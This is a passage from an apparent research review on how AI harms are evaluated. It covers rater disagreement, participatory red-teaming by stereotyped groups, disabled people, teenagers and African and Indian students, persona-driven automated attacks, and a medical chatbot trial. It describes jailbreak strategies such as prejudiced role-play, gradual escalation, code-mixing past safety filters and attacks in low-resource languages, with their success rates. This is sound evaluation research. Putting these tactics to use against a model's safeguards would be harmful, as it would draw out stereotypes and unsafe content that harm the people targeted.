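The most detailed comparison of experts with a diverse crowd is *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), in which both groups judged pictures generated from about 1,000 prompts. The prompts and pictures came from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online contest in which people tried to get harmful images out of image generators with innocent-looking prompts. Five experts judged each picture. They were professional raters trained in safety policy, but not experts in a particular domain such as racism. The crowd was about 630 members of an online research panel, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and about 32 of them judged each picture.

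For about 25% of the pictures, most experts said "safe" but the diverse raters' most common verdict was "unsafe". The two groups disagreed most about bias, a category that covered hate and stereotypes. It included pictures generated from prompts such as "a group of typical scientists". They disagreed less about sexual and violent pictures, and the experts objected to some violent ones that the diverse raters accepted.

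The 25% does not show how often experts miss harm in general, because the researchers chose pictures that divided opinion and favoured those where the experts had disagreed with the contestant who submitted the picture as harmful. All five experts had called 44% of the contest's pictures unsafe, but only 5.5% of the chosen ones. The scoring also made the diverse raters look stricter, because each of them rated how harmful they found the picture and how harmful others would find it, and only the higher answer counted.

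The experts were applying a policy, while the panel members gave their own opinions. Rastogi and colleagues also did not know the experts' demographics, so they could not separate the effects of training and background. In an earlier study of chatbot conversations, however, the experts were more inclined to say "unsafe". The safest conclusion is that these raters, as they applied this policy, let through many stereotypes that other people minded.

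*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 of the panel members' comments, which help to explain what they minded. One set of pictures showed only Black men, and a rater wrote, "All black murderers? Oof." For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 raters chose "sexual" as the reason for harm and 18 chose "stereotype", so people who agree that a picture is harmful may disagree about why. Raters also found distorted faces frightening, although the form had no category for that. Pictures that raters had marked as harmless drew the second-highest number of comments mentioning fear.

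### The DIVE simulation

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, published the ratings as a dataset called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation). It contains 1,000 prompt-image pairs: 450 for bias, 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence. After removing careless raters, the researchers had 31,980 responses from 637 people, scored from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

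Most safety evaluations can afford only three to five ratings per output. The researchers therefore simulated what would happen if all five came from one demographic group:

1. They put one group, such as South Asian raters, in pool A and everyone else in pool B.
2. For each picture, they drew five ratings at random from each pool and averaged them. If only pool A's average was above a set threshold, the picture went on pool A's list.
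3. They repeated the draw 100 times and kept the pictures that made the list in at least half of the rounds.

South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pictures that the remaining raters marked safe. Each group's count is about 6% of the 450 bias pictures and under 3% of the whole dataset. White raters did not flag 17 bias pictures that the other raters flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pictures than men in each category of harm, including most of the pictures that men flagged.

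These differences are small, and the simulation makes them look more certain than they are. With about 32 raters per picture and five ethnic groups, only about six South Asian raters saw any given picture. Drawing five of those six a hundred times mostly returns the same people, so it doesn't test whether six other South Asian raters would have agreed. Running the simulation with six raters picked regardless of ethnicity would have been a useful check, since any small group will be stricter than the rest on some pictures by chance.

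A group can also flag more pictures because it gives higher scores in general. With one threshold for everyone, that group will usually flag more whether or not it understands stereotypes better. When asked how harmful they personally found the pictures, Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 and White raters 0.77. But higher scoring cannot easily explain the Latinx result, because those raters averaged only 0.90.

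The pool was also less diverse than its 30 groups suggest. Everyone lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. The "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians, and the "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East.

### Differences within groups

If group membership strongly shaped people's judgements, members would agree with each other much more than with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in DIVE, corrected both for chance, and divided agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders.

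| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| White, all ages | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Latinx, all ages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| East Asian, aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

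Only the three ratios for Black raters remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of groups they tested. In most groups, members agreed with each other barely more than with outsiders, and older East Asian raters agreed with each other less than with outsiders. Agreement was highest among young Black raters, but it was still only 0.33, so two of them picked at random would often give the same picture different scores.

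The gaps between groups were modest too. If one Black and one White rater each scored how harmful they found a picture, the Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. An organiser who recruits one person from each group will therefore get some of the variety in people's judgements, but differences between these groups don't account for most of it.

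### Earlier studies of chatbot conversations

The image studies built on research from 2023, when Google researchers and colleagues asked raters in the United States and India to judge conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 252 raters' judgements of 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 ratings for each conversation. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

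That example is unusually stark. Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model to find out what held across all the conversations. The model gives each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, because some raters are stricter than others and some conversations are worse than others. It then estimates how ratings vary with gender, ethnicity, age and education. An intersectional version lets these traits interact, so the effect of being a woman can differ between South Asian and East Asian raters.

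Neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a clear difference, but the combination did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely to do so than White men. Comparing all Asian raters with all White raters, or all women with all men, could have hidden both effects because they point in opposite directions.

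These estimates rest on only 46 South Asian raters, 24 whom the study labelled Asian, and 10 Indigenous raters. The model also had no term for country. Many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may come from living there or from how the rating companies recruited. When the model let traits combine, its measured factors explained only slightly more of the variation (29.7%, up from 28.1%). *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise found that demographics had only a weak effect in a set of chatbot safety ratings, where overall agreement was 0.24.

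### Outsiders who see too much harm

STAR's hate speech results fit a common argument for in-group judges, that outsiders overlook harm. The results of *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of toxic language, mostly do not. The study collected ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to that group.

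The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. For most groups, most disagreements were over posts that outsiders called toxic and members considered harmless. The main exception was content about Asians, where outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. With only three people on each panel, some of the disagreement must be due to chance, but chance alone would not produce such a consistent direction.

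False alarms can themselves cause harm if a developer acts on them. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss headscarves because outsiders found the subject offensive serves Muslim users badly. In-group judges are therefore useful for identifying harmless outputs as well as harmful ones.

### When raters disagree with themselves

All these comparisons assume that a rating reflects a settled view. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) by repeating a study of 990 chatbot conversations after four months. Of the nineteen people who took part both times, eleven changed at least ten of their answers to the same questions about the same conversations, and one changed 3,199.

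Ratings of technical danger can also change with a request's wording. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people from an online panel score 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in this set for requests that meant the same thing. Two were for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems. One rater scored the first request 100 and the second 0. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, although 70.8% were within 15 points.

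Ghafouri and colleagues describe many such ratings as "constructed preferences", a term from psychology for judgements that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. This is easy to believe of the ratings about reactors, since a layperson who does not know what the controls do can judge a request only by its tone. A nuclear engineer would probably rate more consistently, but none took part. Three pairs of requests is also a very small sample, and some raters may have seen real differences between requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

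When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Careful people may see more harm, but the difference might also mean very little, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without being careful.

This inconsistency makes small gaps between groups hard to trust, especially when each person rates an output only once. But random inconsistency alone cannot explain why Black raters scored pictures higher than White raters over thousands of ratings. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits also did not predict who was inconsistent, so there is no reason to expect a diverse pool to be less consistent than a uniform one.

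### Demographics as a stand-in for experience

Researchers want to capture lived experience, but they mostly record age, gender and ethnicity because these are easy to ask about. These traits may not reflect a person's experience. In Li and colleagues' study, people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm scores, but ethnicity did not predict scores on its own. All the personal traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%, partly because the researchers had chosen requests that ranged from innocent to flagrant.

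In the same study, raters gave high scores to requests that involved crime, self-harm or danger to children, and lower scores to those that involved psychological or social harm. A panel of lay judges may therefore underrate harms such as exclusion or unhealthy reliance, however varied its members are.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, compared demographics with experience more directly. They trained a model to predict how offensive a particular person would find a piece of text, from 0 to 4. When the model used only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either the person's demographics or their answers about their online habits and experiences, such as whether anyone had targeted them with toxic content, reduced the error to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. The combined result may overstate the method's accuracy, because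 fewer than 9% of the sets of answers were shared by more than one person and the model could have learned to recognise individuals.

Other attempts at prediction have done worse. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that adding raters' demographic groups to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of how individuals would label toxic content. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what one person thinks from the average of a group. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules that raters seem to apply and compares them across groups, but warns against using group patterns to predict an individual's decisions.

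Professional outlook can matter too, as it did for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that moral values and a rater's own habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. But data on values and habits is expensive to collect, so demographics remain a useful substitute. For a specific harm, an organiser can often do better by asking raters directly about relevant experience. Someone recruiting judges for a benefits chatbot should ask who has claimed benefits instead of inferring it from age or ethnicity.

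### How a majority vote hides a minority's objection

A diverse pool of raters achieves little if the organisers reduce its ratings to one verdict. Suppose a picture contains an insult that everyone in one group recognises and nobody else does, and that this group makes up 20% of the pool. If the organisers pick five raters at random and take a majority vote, there is a 67% chance that at least one rater recognises the insult, but only a 6% chance that the three or more needed for a majority do. If the panel has the same proportions as the pool, with one member of the group and four outsiders, the picture always passes by four votes to one.

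Hiring more raters makes this worse. With 25 raters, the chance that the group has a majority falls to about one in 2,700. Extra testers always helped in the discovery model because one report was enough, but under majority voting the group has to outnumber the other raters.

A majority vote can also exaggerate a difference of opinion. If 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters call the lynching-tree conversation unsafe, a panel of five White raters will vote it unsafe 25% of the time and a panel of five Black raters 84% of the time. A developer who sees only the verdict cannot tell how heavily it depended on who was on the panel. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, 40 people rated each conversation and split almost evenly on about a quarter of them, so a panel of three to five could easily have reached either verdict on those conversations.

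Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels can contradict each other. If different panels rate two posts containing the same slur, one post may be labelled hate speech and the other not, even though every rater was consistent. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, White, male perspective.

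### What could replace the vote

The simplest alternative is to treat an output as harmful if any of the five raters objects. In the insulting picture example, this would raise the detection rate from 6% to 67%. But if each rater also had a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless output through carelessness or misreading, 23% of harmless outputs would be labeled harmful. Ratings can vary enough to make this a real risk, so a single objection is a better reason to review an output again than to label it harmful.

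Davani and colleagues train a model to predict each rater's label separately, using a shared representation of the text, and measure how far the predictions differ. The model can still produce a majority verdict, and it matched or beat models trained on majority labels in seven tasks. It can also send a case to a person for review when the predicted raters disagree. The method needs many labels from each rater and can reproduce disagreements only among the original raters.

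*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters raters by how they agree, so it doesn't assume that people of the same age or ethnicity think alike. Rastogi and colleagues tried to imitate the groups in DIVE by telling a small language model to judge each picture as, for example, a young Black woman. The correlation with real ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23, still far too low for the model to replace those raters.

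Fleisig and colleagues give most weight to the people a statement targets. Their system first predicts which group a text could harm and then how members of that group would rate it, so that raters outside the group cannot outvote those in it. They argue that the targeted group has the most at stake and usually the most relevant experience. This approach suits slurs and stereotypes, where the target is usually clear, although members of a group still disagree. It helps little with flattery or bad medical advice, which can harm anyone and which the person affected may not recognise.

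## Probing experiments: affected groups and simulated users as testers

Rating experiments use existing outputs, so they can show who recognises a harm but not who would have elicited it. Testing that would require members of a group and outsiders to probe the same system with the same instructions, and the same judges to rate all the results. STAR came close to this design with its matched attackers and found no clear advantage for members of the targeted group. Most later studies recruited only the affected group, so they describe in detail how its members test but cannot compare them with outsiders.

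### Graduates of regional universities in South Korea

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to red team chatbots for a stereotype about their own group. All were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, which Koreans disparage as *jibangdae*. Many employers, and many families choosing a marriage partner, assume they are less capable than graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. This prejudice is easy to overlook because it looks like a fair judgement of merit.

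After a 20-minute introduction, participants had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to make harmful statements about *jibangdae* graduates. Most chose ChatGPT, and a few used Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. The researchers offered templates with examples from unrelated subjects. Participants rated their own results on the four-point scale that STAR's annotators used, with an extra option for replies too ambiguous to judge.

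Many participants failed at first but improved quickly after one success. They set their tests in situations where they or people they knew had faced prejudice, such as job interviews and blind dates. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built a test around how those parents might talk in private. If a reply made participants uneasy in a familiar way, they pressed further on the same point.

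Participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful (63%), 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. The most common strategy, giving the chatbot a prejudiced character to play, worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Steadily intensifying the conversation worked all nine times, but people probably did this mainly when an attempt was already succeeding.

The participants marked 139 harmful behaviours and 41 safe ones in the chatbots' replies. The most common harmful behaviour, with 35 cases, was assuming that regional universities are inferior. In 27 cases the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, and in 17 it added a prejudice that the participant had not mentioned. The participants were unsure about replies that accurately described how employers behave, which an outsider might well accept. Many rated arguments based on statistics as safe even though they found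 them upsetting.

Kim and colleagues conclude that participants turned their experience of discrimination into expertise. The interviews show convincingly that participants drew on that experience, but not that outsiders would have done worse. Participants speculated that outsiders would lack the material, but a Seoul graduate who has sat on a hiring panel may have heard or made the same remarks. The 63% is also hard to interpret because every attacker judged their own attacks. Adding a second group of 20 Seoul graduates, and having both groups rate all the transcripts, would have separated skill at elicitation from strictness in judging.

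### What probing does to the testers

Participants completed psychological questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. The effect size in the table, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The last two values of d are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Measure | Change | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
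| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The rises in distress and negative feelings are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, and would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing six measures. Kim and colleagues emphasize the contrast between this fall and the stability of personal self-esteem, but with only 20 people, the study could have missed a drop in personal self-esteem smaller than about 0.47. The study also had no comparison group that red teamed a stereotype about somebody else, so part of the distress may come from reading abuse for 45 minutes, whoever its target.

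Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They reported a pounding heart, shame, or a sense that their future might not turn out well. Some began to believe what they read. One said of the chatbot's replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", since a model learns from what a whole society has written. Several people were relieved when their attacks failed and the chatbot would not insult them. But one participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make it call them inferior.

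All this happened despite careful safeguards. Of the 117 people who volunteered, the researchers screened out seven who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time on full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants then had a breathing exercise, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. The researchers did not compare the safeguards, so it is unclear which of them helped, and nobody checked on participants months later. Screening may also narrow what a red team finds, because the people a stereotype has hurt most may know it best.

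Even so, most participants were glad they had taken part, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They said they were proud of their successes and were no longer passive users. Several planned to treat AI outputs more critically or to warn others. The evidence for this gain in agency is weaker than the evidence for distress. It comes from interviews held straight after the session, with volunteers who had just heard from the researchers why red teaming matters, and no questionnaire measured agency before and after. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisers should also count safe replies as achievements, so that testers can succeed even when a chatbot does not insult them.

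In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that red teamers' mental health is a matter of workplace safety. Because red teamers have to act out malicious roles as well as read the results, Pendse and colleagues look for safeguards among actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators.

### Disabled people and teenagers

Affected people can help shape a test before anyone writes the prompts. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) at Microsoft drew on workshops with more than 100 disabled people to define twelve categories of harm, from dangerous advice to pity. Disabled contributors could veto any category. The team then wrote 175 prompts, 81 of them everyday questions, and put them to three models. Four annotators with lived experience of disability judged the 525 replies, with two annotators judging each reply.

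About 14% of the replies to everyday questions were harmful. One told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg had cooked. Another gave someone afraid to leave the house a full list of what could go wrong outside. That reply answers the question, so a tester without that fear could easily mark it as good.

Red teamers and disability specialists wrote the prompts together, so *DisaBench* cannot show that disabled people write more revealing ones. Its evidence is about who recognises harmful replies. A fifth rater, who had red-teaming experience but no lived experience of disability, settled the 143 cases in which the two annotators disagreed, and called 57 of them harmful. The paper reports that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms, but that is one person's judgement of the hardest cases. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.31, and was 0.09 on pity. The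 gap between people and software was far wider, with two automatic filters catching 1% and 2% of the replies that annotators had labelled harmful.

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, gave 17 American teenagers an image generator, an image search and a search bar, and asked them to "break" each one. All of them got at least one result they thought was wrong or harmful. Some discoveries depended on a hobby. A teenager who crocheted saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another noticed that a shark was the wrong species. Two who sat at separate tables both tried "brain rot", a slang term that one of them said only people her age use. But only 10% of the inputs involved such trends, so knowledge specific to their generation played a small part.

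A 15-minute lesson on bias had a larger effect. The share of inputs about identity, such as race or gender, rose from 11% before the lesson to 48% after it. Harmful bias rose from 35% of the problems the teenagers identified to 70%, while misinformation fell from 40% to 23%. There was no control group, so the teenagers might have changed topic anyway. But the lesson's examples were about identity, so it probably steered them towards that topic. Organisers who train lay testers in this way may get more findings on one kind of harm and fewer on others.

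### Testing in other places and languages

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) come closer to having a comparison group in *Going PLACES*. They recruited students in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab to red team image generators, and compared the results with those from Adversarial Nibbler, the online contest that supplied pictures for the rating experiments. Both projects used the same interface. An estimated 57% of the contest's participants came from North America.

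The students submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs as harmful. Many failures did not fit the categories on the form. A request in Ghana for a surgeon from the Ewe people produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. In Karnataka, a picture of children respectfully greeting elders showed a handshake, but the participant expected a child to touch the elder's feet. Some Nigerian students objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about an image that some viewers consider a bad omen.

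These examples strongly suggest that local testers notice harms that a distant crowd would miss. Overall, though, the contest prompts mentioned culturally specific things more often (74% against 58%), although the students' references covered a wider range, including food, places and rituals. The students also had training, 12 weeks to work and daily feedback from supervisors, and the research team urged them to draw on their own surroundings. The contest had no such supervision, and one person wrote much of its most distinctive material. Location therefore explains only part of the difference. The work was also hard on the students. In Punjab, about 39% of them used a counsellor the organisers paid for.

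Many students mixed English with local languages, and the researchers tested whether this got prompts past safety filters. Mixing languages made one filter, ShieldGemma, inconsistent but only slightly more lenient overall. It passed about 39% of the mixed-language prompts whose English translations it flagged, but it also flagged some whose translations it passed. In total, it flagged 4.9% of the original prompts and 5.5% of the translations.

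A model can also look safe in a language because it understands too little of it to be useful. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, translated 400 harmful English requests into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, gave them to six models, and had native speakers judge the replies. For most models, attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages than in English. The gap was widest for GPT-4o Mini, whose attack success rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba. But poor understanding kept the Yoruba rates down. Aya 101, a model built to cover 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

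The native speakers scored comprehension separately from harm, so they could tell a confused answer from a cautious one. A tester who counted only dangerous answers would have recorded the confused ones as good results, even though they would not have helped a Yoruba speaker with an innocent question. But the prompts were translations, so the study does not show what Yoruba speakers would have thought to ask.

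Affected people are not always critical of a system. Yoo, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, had 17 people with experience of depression try a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and found a "stark difference" between the participants' excitement and the concerns that earlier researchers had raised. The participants may have valued something those researchers overlooked. But the participants spent an hour on fairly gentle scenarios, such as setting goals, so they had little chance to see the chatbot's worst failures.

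### Invented people as testers

Human testers are expensive and the work can hurt them, so researchers have also tried simulated ones. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and a larger follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), add personas, which are descriptions of invented people, to the automated red-teaming program RainbowPlus. RainbowPlus takes a list of harmful requests and has a language model rewrite each one to suit a category of risk and a style of attack. PersonaTeaming also gives the model a persona and tells it to write as that person would.

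Some personas are experts, such as a political strategist, and are described by their professional skills and motive. Others are ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor, and are described by their age, religion and wealth. The researchers wrote four personas by hand. In other runs, a language model invented a new persona for each request and scored how well the new and current personas suited the request. The program kept the one with the higher score.

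The follow-up measured attack success rate, with GPT-4o judging which answers were unsafe, and prompt diversity. Diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, so it ranges from 0 for identical prompts to 1 for prompts with no words in common. The table gives averages over six target models.

| Method | Attack success | Prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone (baseline) | 0.153 | 0.592 |
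| With a fixed expert (historical revisionist) | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| With a fixed user (stay-at-home mother) | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| With a fixed user (yoga instructor) | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| With generated users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Generated experts improved on the baseline in both respects, and their attack success was 46% higher. Generated users varied the wording most but were hardly more successful than the baseline. The two handwritten users were worse than the baseline at eliciting unsafe answers. They had done slightly better in the 2025 experiment, where GPT-4o was the only target. The historical revisionist did best, but probably largely because of a tactic that RainbowPlus already used.

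A test can score higher on prompt diversity without finding more kinds of harm. Suppose the program rewrites a request for one dangerous recipe in the voices of a chef, a soldier and a pensioner. The prompts may share few words, but they all test for the same harm. Three questions about benefits that differ only in the disability they name would score low on diversity, yet each could expose a different failure.

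The design also limits which harms the personas can reach. Every prompt is derived from HarmBench, one of the collections that Kaur found to be unlike real queries, so the researchers had largely fixed the range of harms before they added any personas. The automated judge may narrow that range further. Deng and colleagues warned in 2025 that such judges may do poorly on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised groups. In the discovery model, personas can raise the chance of eliciting a harm already on the list, but they do not improve recognition. The simulated users also differ from field testers, since a simulated yoga instructor rewords someone else's harmful request in character, while a real one would mostly ask about other things.

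Deng and colleagues also warn that the personas can be "fairly stereotypical", and that developers might come to treat marginalised identities as convenient means of attack. One of 11 industry practitioners who tried the tool said most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Stereotyped personas are a serious weakness in a test for stereotyping, because the model that writes them may have the same biases as the model under test. Deng and colleagues advise developers to build personas from circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, to have people with relevant experience review them, and to check which groups the set leaves out.

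Personas may be more useful as an aid to human testers. The practitioners wrote their own personas and then edited the prompts generated from them. Those who edited more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68), though a sample of 11 people is too small to be conclusive. Practitioners also held back more when they wrote as "I" than when they wrote about a fictional character. Writing about a character could spare testers like the *jibangdae* graduates some pain, but it might also keep them from drawing on the memories that guided their questions. Neither PersonaTeaming study compared a persona's prompts with those of a real person who fits the description, so their realism is uncertain, as it is for language models that play patients in medical tests.

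## Controlled trials with ordinary users

Simulating users with language models is cheap, but researchers can only find out how realistic the simulated users are by giving real people the same task. A randomised trial does this and also measures the effect of an AI system. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, and then compare the results.

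### Ten medical scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a controlled trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, which they chose from a five-point scale ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The scenarios addressed the reader as the patient and included irrelevant personal details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

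Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. Three groups had to consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

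The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. This implies that the control group named one at most about 48% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

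Whether people chose the right course of action matters more for safety, because a patient who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still gets seen. The chatbots did no detectable harm on that measure, but they didn't help either. Without a control group, someone could have blamed the chatbots for wrong choices that people make just as often with a search engine.

### Where the right answers got lost

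Chatbot users could usually name a relevant condition only if it came up in the conversation and they picked it out. Bean and colleagues measured how often the models mentioned one.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average fell from about 95% to 69% when participants rather than researchers described the case. It then fell by at least as much again because participants omitted from their final lists relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

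The researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could suggest. One participant justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

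The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another recommended calling both a partial US telephone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

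Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each mistake is, but the drop from 95% to 69% comes from the whole trial. Clinicians who red team a medical chatbot would probably miss much of this problem, because they know which symptoms to mention and can recognise the right suggestion.

The participants were not ill, however. Someone with a real headache knows how quickly it came on, while the volunteers had to find that detail in a paragraph. A real patient also has more reason to take care than someone paid £2.25, but a frightened one may describe symptoms less clearly. The trial shows that these failures happen, but its percentages may not apply to people seeking help for themselves.

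### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Developers often use medical exam questions to judge whether a model is ready for the public. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

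The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to consult one of the three models. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for the human participants.

The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course or all ten chose a wrong one. Scenarios that were hard for them were not reliably hard for real users. When simulated patients' success at choosing a course rose by ten percentage points between scenarios, real users' success rose by only two to three points. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real users' success. These estimates are rough because each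 model was tested on only ten scenarios, but they give developers little reason to trust simulated patients to find the scenarios where real users struggle.

Researchers have since tried to make simulated patients less helpful. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) instructs them to be vague about details such as where a symptom is and when it began, and clinicians judged these patients more realistic than an earlier version. Such vagueness could reproduce the incomplete descriptions in Bean and colleagues' trial, but to reproduce the rest of the failure, simulated patients would also have to overlook correct suggestions as often as people do.

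### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

All three models were old by the time the trial appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit.

Later work has tested newer models without human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on messages written in a patient's style. It attributes part of the measured failure to the format of the test. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions before they give advice. Doctors ask such questions when they take a patient's history, and the paper cites a classic study in which the referral letter and history alone led to the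 final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, doubt that models ask for more information when they need it. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given the complete history and in just 13.8% when given only a fifth of the information.

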